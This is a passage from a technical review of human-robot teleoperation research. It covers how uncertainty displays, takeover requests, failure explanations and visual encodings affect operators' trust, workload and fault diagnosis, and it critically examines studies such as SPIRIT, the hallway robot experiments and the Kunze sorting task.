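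Another of the team's experiments also found that operators can trust a robot more without making better use of its autonomy. The researchers changed the interface so that operators knew less about the robot's surroundings. These operators relied more on full autonomy and trusted the robot more, although it did not perform significantly better and they rated its performance lower. The team's explanation is that people relied on the robot because driving by hand had become harder. An operator with a poor camera view may also rely more on the robot, when they are least able to notice its errors without help from a display.

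The effect on trust was more favorable in an online experiment described in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022). People guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch between remote control and autonomy. Before the task, some received the robot's own estimate of how well it would do, a form of task-success confidence based on a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Receiving the estimate improved performance, slightly increased self-reported trust, and brought operators' trust into line with the robot's proficiency.

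That last result depends on how the study measured trust, which was mainly by how people divided control between themselves and the robot. In the hallway experiment, that division changed while reported trust stayed the same. So the finding may only mean that people used autonomy where the robot was good at the task, which is arguably what matters for safety. If so, the two experiments agree more than their conclusions about trust suggest, although moving a robot across a grid on a web page is much easier than steering one between boxes.

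The timing of the information also differed. A report before the task requires no attention while the robot is moving and can help an operator decide whether to start in autonomous mode. But it can't warn of a failure that develops later, such as a position estimate that drifts on the way to the shelf.

### A younger group with the display

The operators who saw the hallway indicator were 22.2 years old on average, compared with 37.4 for those who did not. The team also ran the conditions as separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people from one pool.

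This age gap matters because the team found that older operators tended to stay in a mode they were comfortable with and switched less often. The chapter in Mittu and colleagues warns that older operators are more likely to allocate control poorly and perform worse, and recommends giving them more training. A group 15 years younger might therefore have switched more and driven better even without an indicator. Age could account for part of the benefit, but the published comparison does not show how much.

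The higher workload is harder to attribute to age. The team suggests that staying in one mode may have increased older operators' workload, but that would make the younger group's workload lower, and it was higher. The evidence that the display increases workload is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it helps.

In another of the team's experiments, operators improved in much the same way without any confidence display. When the researchers made the driving easier, operators again allocated control better, made fewer wrong turns, hit fewer objects and finished sooner. The team suspects that easier driving left them more attention for watching the robot. If good supervision depends mainly on spare attention, a display has to save the operator more attention than it takes to read. Designers could also aim for the same improvement by simplifying the controls.

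People who were familiar with robots trusted this robot less and allocated control better, but they reported a higher workload and did not perform better overall. Professional operators may already know many of the cues that a confidence display would give a novice, so the display might help them less. But they may also be better at acting on it.

### Showing confidence only when the robot is failing

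Yanco concludes from the hallway experiment that designers should give operators feedback when the robot is failing and omit it when the robot is working properly. In their chapter, the team similarly advises designers to show only information that is essential at that moment, and to choose the kind of feedback according to its purpose. A confidence indicator will probably change what operators do temporarily, whereas an explanation of the usual causes of low confidence could change their understanding permanently.

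The rule of showing the indicator only during failures is a sensible response to the extra workload, but the team did not test it with any group in the hallway. It would save people the effort of watching a display that rarely changes, which drivers disliked about the heartbeat, but it would not reduce the effort of switching modes. It also assumes that the robot can detect its own failures. Operators will take a missing indicator to mean that all is well, so they would get no warning if the robot parked at the wrong bay with high confidence.

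Alerts can also come too late to be useful. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which the same kind of robot made errors on a similar course. After each wrong turn, operators heard their total number of wrong turns and the penalty. Of 400 mode switches in the runs with unreliable periods, only 39 followed a warning. The rest were unprompted, perhaps because operators had seen the robot head the wrong way. Showing a drop in confidence before an error gives operators time to prevent it.

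Among operators who switched after a warning, those who had received more warnings took longer to respond to the latest one (correlation 0.475). They also trusted the robot less (−0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people stop attending to repeated alarms. They also suggest that when a system keeps failing, operators cannot tell its errors from their own, so they settle for the easier mode.

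Cause and effect could also be reversed in both correlations. Warnings accumulated until the operator switched, so slow responders would receive more of them. Leaving the robot in autonomous mode longer would also give it more chances to make a wrong turn. The analysis is a reason to be careful with repeated alerts, but it is weak evidence that the alerts made people slower.

### Robots that only ask for help

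Some systems go further than showing uncertainty only when it matters. They never display the estimate, and just contact a person when they need help. ThriftyDAgger, a method for teaching robots through human interventions, calls for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, and tries to stay within a budget for the supervisor's time. In their comparison of earlier systems, Lee and colleagues list ThriftyDAgger as having neither force feedback nor a 3D visual display.

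PATO, a system by Dass, Pertsch and colleagues for collecting robot demonstrations, carries out repetitive motions automatically and requests operator input when it is uncertain which behavior should come next. This lets one person run several robots at once. The operator mainly learns which robot needs a decision now.

REALM, which Hagenow and Shah presented in 2025, uses the spread of a policy's possible actions to choose what kind of help to request. The operator may have to pick from a few options, correct the robot's motion, or control it fully. The method estimates how much each kind of help would reduce the policy's uncertainty and weighs this against the effort required of the operator. The operator can learn a little about the problem from the request. A choice between two grasps, for example, implies that the robot has found the object but that the policy is uncertain about how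 to hold it.

Systems in which the robot asks for help are attractive when one person looks after many robots, because nobody can watch ten confidence readings at once. Success with these systems shows that the robot asked at useful times and that people gave useful answers, but it isn't evidence that displaying uncertainty helps. The operator may have been busy with another robot until the request arrived, so these systems also need a way to bring the operator up to date, which could include a display.

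### SPIRIT's headset and guiding forces

SPIRIT combines a display with automatic switching that turns off a robot's guidance when its perception becomes too uncertain. Lee and colleagues built it around a robotic arm on a platform that hangs from a crane and steadies itself with propellers. The system is intended for places such as refineries, where the arm might close a valve that people should not go near.

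The operator holds a second robotic arm, which sends hand movements to the remote one and returns forces. A neural network compares data from a 3D sensor with a digital model of the site to work out where the valve is, and estimates the uncertainty of its answer. SPIRIT uses the estimated position to generate forces that pull the arm toward the valve. If the operator's command is $a_h$ and the guidance is $a_a$, the robot carries out

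$$a = \alpha a_h + (1-\alpha)a_a, \qquad \alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) > \beta \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the position and rotation estimates, and $\beta$ is a threshold set from the highest variance under normal conditions. Suppose the operator pushes right with 10 newtons while mistaken guidance pushes left with 6. The arm receives only 2 newtons to the right with the guidance on, and the operator's full 10 newtons once it is off.

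A mixed-reality headset shows live video, a 3D model of the scene, the level of uncertainty and who has control. Sounds also convey the uncertainty. The operator can change the level of control with a foot pedal. The operator feels the guidance forces by hand, so someone who ignored the headset could still feel the guidance disappear.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the system to grasp the valve without seeing the robot directly. They tried three versions in which perception worked, then two in which it had failed.

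| What the operator used | State of perception | Succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control with video on a monitor | Not used for guidance | 13 of 15 | 160 s |
| Manual control with headset and force feedback | Not used for guidance | 14 of 15 | 149 s |
| SPIRIT | Working | 15 of 15 | 62 s |
| Guidance that ignored uncertainty | Emulated failure | 6 of 15 | 335 s |
| SPIRIT | Induced failure | 15 of 15 | 78 s |

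When perception failed, success was 100% with SPIRIT and 40% with the system that ignored uncertainty. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the systems differed in more than what they showed the operator. SPIRIT also removed its faulty guidance automatically, so the operator no longer had to work against it. Once that guidance was gone, an operator might have done just as well without a confidence display.

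The researchers also simulated failures differently for the two systems. For SPIRIT, they added random noise to the 3D sensor data, which raised the estimated uncertainty and triggered the switch. Doing the same to the system that kept following its faulty perception could have broken the hardware, so they instead shook its guidance back and forth ten times per second, with an amplitude of 10 centimeters. The 40% is therefore the success rate of people trying to grasp a valve while a force shook the arm. Lee and colleagues point out that a real failure could be worse, for instance if a sudden error in the valve's estimated rotation drove the arm into something. But a milder error might be easier to overcome than constant shaking.

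The runs with working perception give a rough idea of what the interface contributes on its own. Moving from a monitor to the headset and force feedback, with control still fully manual, saved 11 seconds on average, but times varied by more than 100 seconds from person to person, and ratings of workload and usability hardly changed. Adding guidance cut the average time by more than half and reduced workload. This suggests that most of SPIRIT's advantage came from the guidance. The manual versions don't test the confidence display either, because they had no automation whose confidence an operator would need to know.

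Operators also took much less time using SPIRIT with failed perception (78 seconds) than using manual control with the same headset (149 seconds), even though switching off SPIRIT's guidance should leave them with roughly manual control. They may have improved with practice by then, or the guidance may have worked for part of the run.

At the end of the study, participants rated five statements from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 8 ("completely applies").

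| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| I was aware of the robots' positions and actions | 5.1 |
| I could anticipate the robot's actions | 5.2 |
| I was aware of how much control I had | 6.1 |
| Force feedback helped me be aware of shifts in control | 6.3 |
| Mixed reality helped me be aware of shifts in control | 6.8 |

Lee and colleagues take the last two ratings as validation of their interface, and describe them as showing that it helped people understand the robot's confidence and authority. The statements themselves mention only shifts in authority. None asks whether people knew how uncertain the robot's perception was. Participants answered once, after using every version, so the ratings can't show that awareness was higher with one version than with another. (The averages also fit 16 respondents better than the 15 whom the study reports.)

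The ratings show that people liked the headset and felt they knew who was in control. They were less sure of where the robot was and what it would do next, which are the parts of situation awareness that matter most for avoiding a collision. In the heartbeat experiment, participants answered questions with right and wrong answers while the simulation was stopped. A similar test would have been more informative here than ratings, which only record impressions.

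SPIRIT has one advantage over the hallway and driving experiments, because the robot computed its uncertainty from its own sensor data. In a mock-up of an industrial site, the researchers corrupted the data without telling the operator, for about ten seconds in one case. The estimated variance rose, the guidance switched off, and the operator controlled the arm alone until perception recovered, and still completed the task. However, the researchers had already used this kind of noise to choose their uncertainty method. The estimate also covered only the valve's position, so it would not detect a bad movement selected by a policy that had located the valve correctly.

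As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, switching to manual control also works only if the person can do the task manually. This may be difficult when the task is folding a shirt with a two-armed robot.

### Varying only the display

The hallway experiment came closest to isolating the effect of a display, since the robot and course were the same with and without the indicator. However, its confidence signal was scripted, and its groups differed in age. SPIRIT used a real uncertainty estimate, but it combined the display with automatic switching, and its baseline condition involved a different failure. A better experiment would use a real estimate and change only whether the display is shown.

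An experiment could use SPIRIT's task and randomly assign people to four groups. Every group would face the same corrupted sensor data, and the guidance forces would be limited so that a mistake could not damage the arm. In two groups, the guidance would switch off automatically. In the other two, the operator would have to notice the problem and press the pedal. Within each pair, only one group would see and hear how uncertain the robot was. All four would still see who was in control, so the groups would not differ in what they knew about the handover.

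Comparing the two pedal groups would show whether the display helps people reject bad guidance sooner. Comparing the two automatic groups would show whether it helps them after they have control, for example because they know not to rely on the valve position in the 3D model. SPIRIT's published comparison is closest to comparing the automatic group with a display to the pedal group without one, so it can't separate these two effects from the effect of the automatic switch.

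The displayed uncertainty should come from the robot's own estimate, including its false alarms and the failures it misses. Another group could get a plain alert when the displayed uncertainty rises, a control the driving studies lacked. To apply the results to a VLA, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a learned policy and its own failures, since operators may find a spread of possible actions harder to use than an uncertain estimate of a valve's position.

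Such a study would need to be larger than previous ones. Detecting a rise in success from 80% to 95% takes about 75 people per group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Timing each intervention, counting collisions and asking factual questions during the task would give useful results with fewer people. These measures would also show whether operators who finished the job had understood what went wrong.

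## Do they help the operator find what went wrong?

Operators can take over safely, by braking or pulling the arm back to prevent a collision, without knowing why the robot stopped, but they need to find the fault to get it working again. There is little evidence that uncertainty displays help them find it. Experiments rarely measure this, and those that come closest to measuring it suggest that operators need to know which part of the robot has a problem and, if possible, why.

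### Measuring diagnosis

Studies could measure diagnosis directly by recording whether the operator names the faulty component, how many wrong repairs come before the right one, and how long the right one takes. Takeover research seldom records these. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual measures: timing, such as the delay before a driver responds; quality, such as crash rate and time to collision; and ratings of usability and situation awareness. A driver can do well on all of these without knowing whether a dirty camera or a worn lane marking led to the request.

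The robot experiments also don't show whether operators found what went wrong. Wrong turns in the hallway and successful grasps with SPIRIT measure whether people completed the task. The study of pilots using the icing aid comes closer, because pilots who saw the aid's confidence reversed a response that wasn't working more often. But a reversal shows only that a pilot gave up on one response, not that the next diagnosis was correct.

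### One score, several faults

Suppose the robot at the shelf displays a single estimate of its chance of fetching the mug. To succeed, it needs the right position, a correct detection and a grasp that its policy can carry out. If the probabilities of these are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and they are independent, the overall chance is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.41$$

The result is still 0.41 if the detection or the grasp is the uncertain part instead. That number is a good reason for the operator to step in, but it doesn't show whether to correct the position, point out the mug or steer the arm by hand.

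An operator with only this number has to guess the fault from how common each one is. In *BINDER*'s trials, 18 attempts failed before the robot had hold of the object: 9 at the grasp, 6 in navigation and 3 in detection. An operator who tried the repairs in that order would fix half of the failures on the first try, but would make 12 wrong repairs in fixing the rest. At the shelf, the operator would move the arm first, even though the robot may be facing the wrong bay.

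Separate scores for each function can still mislead the operator when one fault causes another. If the robot parks at the neighboring bay, the mug is out of view, so the detector finds nothing and the policy receives a scene unlike those in its training data. The detection and policy scores may both be bad while the position ellipse stays small, and an operator who starts with the worst score would look for the fault in the wrong place. It makes more sense to check the position first, since detection and movement both depend on it and the check doesn't require moving the arm.

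### Separate readings for steering and speed

In cars, the equivalent is a display of how unsure the automation is about each driving function. Kunze et al. (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety*, proposed studying such displays, with steering and speed control as example functions. Kunze's 2019 thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, which also contains the heartbeat experiment, reports a simulator study of the idea. The display helped less experienced drivers most with takeovers. Interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major limit on the benefit.

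Experienced drivers may already be able to tell from the road which function is about to perform poorly, in which case separate readings would give them more to watch without telling them much new. Operators of a newly trained robot may be more like novice drivers, since nobody has years of experience with how that policy fails. Separate readings may therefore help more in robots than in cars, but they would probably also increase the operator's workload, especially with four signals instead of two.

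Kunze, Summerskill, Marshall and Filtness tried to limit the workload by drawing each function's uncertainty onto the driver's view of the road. In their study, 46 participants sorted examples from low to high uncertainty. The sorting task tests whether people can read the levels, but not whether they can find a fault.

Steering and speed are also things a driver can take over, rather than parts that can break. A high reading for steering is a good reason to hold the wheel, but either worn lane markings or a dirty camera could cause it. Which one it is may not matter to a driver who only has to steer, but someone who has to get the car driving itself again would need to know.

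### Why the failed step is not enough

The most direct test of diagnosis used words instead of numbers. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) asked people without robotics expertise to work out why a simulated robot had failed to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and how to fix the problem. The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in the first round, assuming they were not novices.

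Participants saw animated snapshots of the robot's actions before each failure and three views of the final scene. They judged six failures without help, then twelve more with one of four kinds of explanation or none. When an object was hidden, the shortest explanation was that the robot could not find it. Another version added the reason, that the object was hidden from view. Two further versions also included the last step the robot had completed, scanning its current location.

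Explanations that gave the reason for a failure helped people name the cause significantly more than explanations that gave only the failed action. They also led to better solutions than no explanation. The version with both the reason and the last completed step did best overall. It was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people could not see in the scene.

People unsurprisingly name the cause better after reading it. The result for the shorter explanations is more informative because they resemble a separate uncertainty reading for each function. A detection confidence of 20% gives the operator much the same information as "could not find the object". Both point to the detector, but neither shows whether the object is hidden or missing, and the two faults need different solutions. Das and colleagues did not test any numerical display, so this comparison is only an analogy.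 They also scored accuracy rather than speed and did not have participants carry out a repair.

A robot must identify what went wrong before it can explain it. Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write the explanations from a simulated robot's internal data. On scenes from an unfamiliar office, about 82% of its explanations exactly matched the correct ones. It had trouble distinguishing objects that were too far away from objects that were too close to others.

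In a second experiment with 41 people, the generated explanations helped participants name causes about as much as the handwritten ones did. Participants' solutions also improved compared with no explanation, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). This test probably overstates how well the network performs, because Das and colleagues chose the best of ten trained versions using the same office scenes they then showed to participants.

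### More detail at the takeover request

Colley and colleagues varied how much information a car gave drivers when it asked them to take over. In their online experiment, 225 people watched a one-minute video of an automated drive toward roadworks on a highway. The request came 11 seconds before the video ended. Eight groups saw displays with different amounts of detail, and four of these groups also heard spoken information. A ninth group got no request, as if the automation had failed silently.

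The sparsest display, called "abstract", showed only that a takeover was necessary and how much time remained. Others gave the reason for the request, or facts such as the speed limit and nearby vehicles, and the most detailed display highlighted objects in the scene itself. Afterward, participants answered four factual questions: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what color the vehicle ahead was.

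| Average result | No request | Sparsest display, visual only | Most detailed display, visual only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The vehicle asked me to take over in time" (1–5) | 2.36 | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| "I could have taken over control" (1–5) | 3.24 | 4.44 | 4.20 |
| Correct answers out of 4 | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.72 |

People who saw the sparsest display felt significantly better prepared than people who got no request, but they knew no more about the scene. They scored lower on the factual questions, though that difference could be due to chance. Only people who saw the most detailed visual display rated their own awareness significantly higher than people who got no request did. Both groups averaged 1.72 correct answers, so the higher rating did not reflect better knowledge of the scene.

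Among the eight displays, more detail went with better answers. In one group whose display included the speed limit, 64% knew it, compared with 8% of a group whose display gave the reason for the request. This suggests people can take in a specific fact within a few seconds, at least when they don't expect to have to do anything else, which is mildly encouraging for displays that identify a fault.

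Colley and colleagues conclude that conveying the need to take over is enough. That may be reasonable for roadworks, where the driver can see the reason through the windshield. Their experiment can't show whether it is enough for diagnosis, because nobody had to drive, no display showed an uncertainty value, and none of the four questions was about the cause of the request.

### Drawing detections over the scene

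A robot can also overlay its detections on the camera image, either by drawing a box around each object or by coloring every pixel by object type (semantic segmentation). At the shelf, a mug in plain view with no box or color would suggest that the detector had missed it. A box labeled "bowl" around the mug would show that the detector had misidentified it. If the label is right, the operator can rule out the detector and look for the cause elsewhere.

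*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested segmentation with 32 people in a driving simulation and 41 who watched real road video. Showing the segmentation colors in augmented reality improved situation awareness while mental effort stayed low. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* (Brandt et al., 2025) suggests that colored pixels may make the software more transparent than boxes do, because they are closer to how it works.

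Showing more of the car's reasoning does not always help. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people rated overlays of the car's predictions worse than overlays of what it had detected or what it planned to do. In another study by Colley's group, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort, while showing the car's own planned path increased trust.

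The 2022 study also found that people who disliked an overlay judged the car's abilities to be worse, so an operator looking for a fault might mistake a poorly drawn overlay for poor perception. Otherwise, the choice of design may matter less than having one at all. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four designs in virtual reality. All four increased trust and perceived safety but hardly differed from one another, though modest differences could easily have gone undetected with only 20 participants.

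An overlay can also partly replace the original image, which saves bandwidth in remote operation. Two user studies in *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* found that scenes in which only selected types of object were colored usually worked as well as a realistic view, and sometimes better. The operator still needs the original image for diagnosis, because if the software missed the mug, the overlay won't color it.

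In these studies, situation awareness means awareness of the road, not of the detector's errors. A test of diagnosis would count how many of those errors operators spot. Objects the detector missed would probably be the hardest to catch, because the operator has to notice a missing label. Ten correct labels may even make an unlabeled eleventh object less noticeable.

### Recognizing a wrong position

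A position ellipse gives the operator clues about what went wrong. If it covers two bays, the robot could be at either. If it keeps growing as the robot drives, the robot isn't finding landmarks. A long, thin ellipse along the aisle means that the sensors show the robot's distance from the shelves but not how far along the aisle it is. If the standard deviation is 3 cm and the estimate suddenly jumps by a meter, either the old position or the new one is almost certainly wrong.

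If the software identified the wrong bay early and the ellipse has stayed small since, none of these clues appears, and the operator has to compare the estimated position with what the sensors currently detect.

Uviz, an interface described in *Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Vehicle*, draws a live scan from lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses, over the stored scan for the robot's estimated position. The points turn pink as the two scans diverge and cyan as they converge. Separate panels show the robot's spatial uncertainty and orientation. The designers built Uviz for researchers who monitor a robot remotely, but they report no test of whether people find position errors with it.

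The pattern of the mismatch could also help identify the error. If the estimated position is off by a vector $\mathbf{e}$, a flat surface that faces in direction $\mathbf{n}$ appears to shift by

$$d = |\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{n}|$$

A 30 cm position error along the aisle moves the end panel of a shelf by 30 cm but leaves its long front looking aligned. The shift caused by a heading error grows with distance. If the heading is off by 2°, a surface 1 m away shifts by about 3.5 cm and one 5 m away by about 17 cm.

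| What the operator sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Surfaces that face the same way all shift by the same amount | Wrong position |
| The gap grows with distance | Wrong heading |
| One object is out of place and the rest fits | Someone moved the object after the robot mapped the room |
| Everything fits, but the bay number is wrong | The robot is at a bay that looks identical to the right one |

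The last row is the difficult case. In a storeroom with identical bays, the scan at bay 7 may fit the map of bay 6 almost perfectly. The operator could notice the error only from something distinctive, such as the bay number in the camera image. An interface for this robot should therefore show the expected bay number next to the live camera image.

Position errors can also arise between a robot's camera and its gripper. Vyas (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Aided Robot Teleoperation System*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, studied a rover with a camera on one arm and a gripper on the other. Once the camera finds a knob, the software converts the knob's position from the camera's viewpoint to the gripper's in a chain of steps through both arms and their bases, and each step adds error. Vyas's method combines these errors in real time into one uncertainty estimate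 at the gripper, which the operator could see on a display.

Suppose three independent steps have standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1 mm along one axis. The total is then

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.7 \text{ mm}$$

The 3 mm step accounts for 64% of the total variance. A display that broke the total down this way would show the operator which step is normally the least accurate, but that step may not be the faulty one. If a knock shifts the camera mount, the mount's modeled uncertainty stays the same even though its actual error has grown.

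Vyas's experiments tested the error models and how they combine, but not whether operators could use the display. Vyas also describes an earlier experiment in which an astronaut on the International Space Station, controlling a rover on the ground, felt through the joystick that a peg was misaligned with its hole and corrected it. Touch can thus reveal a small position error without an uncertainty estimate, though an operator at the shelf would rather find the error before the arm hits something.

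### A robot arm that swells when it is unsure

One of the closest tests of whether a display helps people locate a robot's uncertainty comes from robot teaching. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues (2021) covered a robot arm in plastic pouches that inflated when the robot was unsure what to do. People taught the robot by pushing its arm through a task, so they could feel the pouches swell under their hands.

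The researchers had trained the robot on five expert demonstrations of each task, with either the first or the last part removed. Ten participants then guided the arm through the whole task and tried to notice where the robot was unsure. In a second demonstration, they repeated only that part. Each participant did this with the pouches around the arm, with pouches lying on the table, and with a percentage on a screen.

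Participants spent less time on the second demonstration with the pouches around the arm than with the pouches on the table or the percentage on the screen, and the robot's uncertainty fell further. They also spent more of that demonstration on the correct part than they did with the pouches on the table, but the advantage over the screen was not significant (p = 0.287). Participants therefore taught the robot better with the pouches around the arm than with the percentage, but there is no clear evidence that this display helped them locate the problem.

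Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues suggest that people kept pausing to look up at the screen, which made their demonstrations longer and less smooth. That would explain how two displays could be about equally good for finding the right part but lead to different results. But with ten people, the experiment could have missed a real difference in how well the displays helped them find the part.

No participants taught the robot without uncertainty information, so the experiment can't show how much either display improved on guessing. Guessing might have worked fairly well because the missing part was always at the start or the end, though some participants didn't expect it at the start. One asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" A correct answer also reveals only where the robot is unsure, not why. If it is unsure while closing a drawer, the handle may be hard to see or the movement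 may be unfamiliar.

*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) extended the design to three separate signals, which could represent different features of the task. People identified the signals with 94.5% accuracy. They taught a robot better when all three signals were together where they held the arm than when the signals were spread along it. A display for several functions might work best if the operator can check all of them in one place.

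The pouches are less suited to showing exact values. Around the middle of the scale, people could reliably feel which of two levels was higher only if they differed by at least about 11 percentage points of uncertainty. In a follow-up test without a time limit, people took about 25 seconds to compare two levels. Noticing that a pouch has inflated is evidently much quicker, since people did so while moving the arm. But they had their hands on the robot, so a remote operator would need something similar in a joystick or glove.

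### When to answer and when to take control

A robot can also be unsure because its instruction fits more than one action, even when nothing is broken. If someone asks the robot to put a cup in "a bin" and there are two bins, the operator only has to say which one. Steering the arm there would take more effort and might leave the robot just as unsure next time. But if the policy can't place the cup in the chosen bin, the operator has to correct the movement.

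Policy uncertainty alone can't distinguish these cases, because the candidate actions may vary widely when the policy can reach both bins and hardly at all when it keeps making the same mistake.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that compares the likely outcomes instead. The policy proposes ten sequences of actions, and a second model predicts how each would turn out. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words and estimates the probability $P(y)$ that each outcome $y$ is what the user wants. "None of the above" is always one of the options. The system then keeps every option that reaches a cutoff:

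$$C = \{\,y : P(y) \geq 1 - \hat{q}\,\}$$

The value of $\hat{q}$ comes from past examples with known answers. Suppose the cutoff $1-\hat{q}$ is 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.45 for the clean bin, 0.40 for the dirty bin and 0.15 for neither. Both bins are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one the user means. If only one outcome remains, the robot goes ahead, unless that outcome is "none of the above", in which case it asks a person to correct its movement. It also asks for a correction if the user's answer to a question rules out everything the policy can do.

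With ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a similar system that never asked. It also reduced physical help. In the cup task, people intervened for an average of 6% of each run, compared with 10% when people decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of human help, so the comparison depends partly on how much effort a question takes.

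The robot diagnosed the problem itself in these experiments, so they do not show whether an operator could use a display to tell the two problems apart. The type of request does give the operator a suitable task, though. A display could help a little more by showing the remaining options. For example, an operator who sees "clean bin" and "dirty bin" knows that the robot has at least recognized the bins.

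*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a Brown University dissertation, adds a third possibility, that the robot's internal model of the world is out of date. The robot may understand the request and move exactly as planned, but reach for a mug where it stood an hour ago. Answering a question would not fix this. Steering the arm might rescue the current attempt, but the next one could fail in the same way unless someone updates the model.

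One of Quartey's systems shows how the robot has interpreted an instruction, another keeps an editable 3D model of the scene, and a third predicts what each movement should achieve. An operator could compare all three with the camera image. For example, if the robot's record shows the mug in the gripper but the camera shows an empty gripper, the operator knows that the grasp failed and that the record needs correcting before the robot drives away.

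## Which ways of showing uncertainty have been tested?

An interface can encode the same uncertainty estimate as a percentage, a color, a cone on the ground or a vibration in the seat. Researchers have compared many such encodings by asking people to sort pictures or rate videos, but only a few by having people take over or steer. The tests that involved control favor signals people can notice without looking away from their task, and displays that show where the machine will go next.

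### Numbers and bars

A number can be exact, but operators have to look straight at it, and those who check it only occasionally have to remember the last reading to notice a change. A bar is easier to compare with a fixed mark, such as the level at which a person should take over, though operators still have to glance at it.

The heartbeat and seven-bar displays helped drivers, but neither experiment compared numbers with pictures. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which graphics conveyed uncertainty about as effectively as words or numbers. It also describes a 2011 experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson with an automated aid for identifying military targets. The display showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, either separately from the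 target's identity or combined with it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with identity. For a robot, this suggests putting detection confidence on the box around the mug instead of in a panel at the side of the screen.

Bars and percentages can also slow people down. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues in which both encodings reduced trust in an automated car and increased interaction time, compared with showing no uncertainty. Lower trust may be appropriate if the car is unreliable, but extra interaction time is a drawback during a takeover.

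### Eleven encodings in a sorting task

Kunze and colleagues compared 11 encodings of uncertainty by drawing them over a picture of a road, as an augmented-reality windshield might. About half of the 46 participants saw a broad overlay on the lane, representing the car's steering. The others saw bars representing braking and acceleration. Each encoding had three levels, and participants ranked the three pictures by urgency.

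The researchers chose the word "urgency" because people in pilot tests had struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability. Designers who label something "uncertainty" on an operator's screen may run into the same problem.

Each participant's score was the share of picture pairs they put in the expected order. A participant who chose low, high, medium had two of the three pairs right and scored 0.67. Random sorting would average about 0.5. Kunze and colleagues scored each encoding in whichever direction gave the higher average, which slightly raises the scores of weak encodings.

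| Encoding | What changes | Steering | Braking and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | Blue, purple, red | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Saturation | Strength of the color | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Lightness | Light to dark | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Flashing | Rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Transparency | How much shows through | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Orientation | Angle of the lines or bars | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Size | Area or thickness | 0.75 | 0.91 |
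| Movement | Speed | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Position | Lane width or bar height | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Blur | Sharpness of the edges | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Grain | Coarseness of the pattern | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Color and animation worked best overall, although movement worked much less well for braking and acceleration. Participants also rated hue as the encoding best suited to its purpose, with an average of 83 out of 100 for steering and 79 for braking and acceleration. No other encoding averaged more than about 68.

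People tended to prefer the encodings they had sorted quickly, and they may simply be used to red as a warning. The choice of colors matters too. Kunze and colleagues note that hue had done poorly in map research that used olive, green and purple. They add that colors' meanings vary across cultures and that daylight may make some overlays hard to see.

Agreeing on an order is only part of what an operator needs to act. The sorting task showed the pictures side by side, but an operator sees one level at a time and has to recognize it without the others for comparison. The operator must also notice the change while doing something else, and know how to respond. A driver may see that purple is more urgent than blue but not know whether purple means taking the wheel. The task tested none of these abilities, and Kunze and colleagues call for further tests in a moving scene.

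### Blur and transparency

Mapmakers use blur for uncertain data, and it seems a natural way to show that something is vague, but it hides detail the viewer may need. On a robot's video feed, people could also mistake it for an out-of-focus camera.

More seriously, people may read blur backward. In earlier map research by MacEachren and colleagues, more blur meant more uncertainty, but in the sorting task, people more often treated the sharpest version as the most urgent. The results for size, lightness and saturation were also the reverse of the map findings. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the question people were asked explains the difference, because uncertainty on a map means vague information, while in an automated car it means that someone should pay attention.

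If a robot's interface blurs the box around a mug because the detection is uncertain, the operator may look at the sharp boxes around other objects instead, although the mug is the one that needs checking. A color scale from blue to red has the advantage that people already associate red with urgency.

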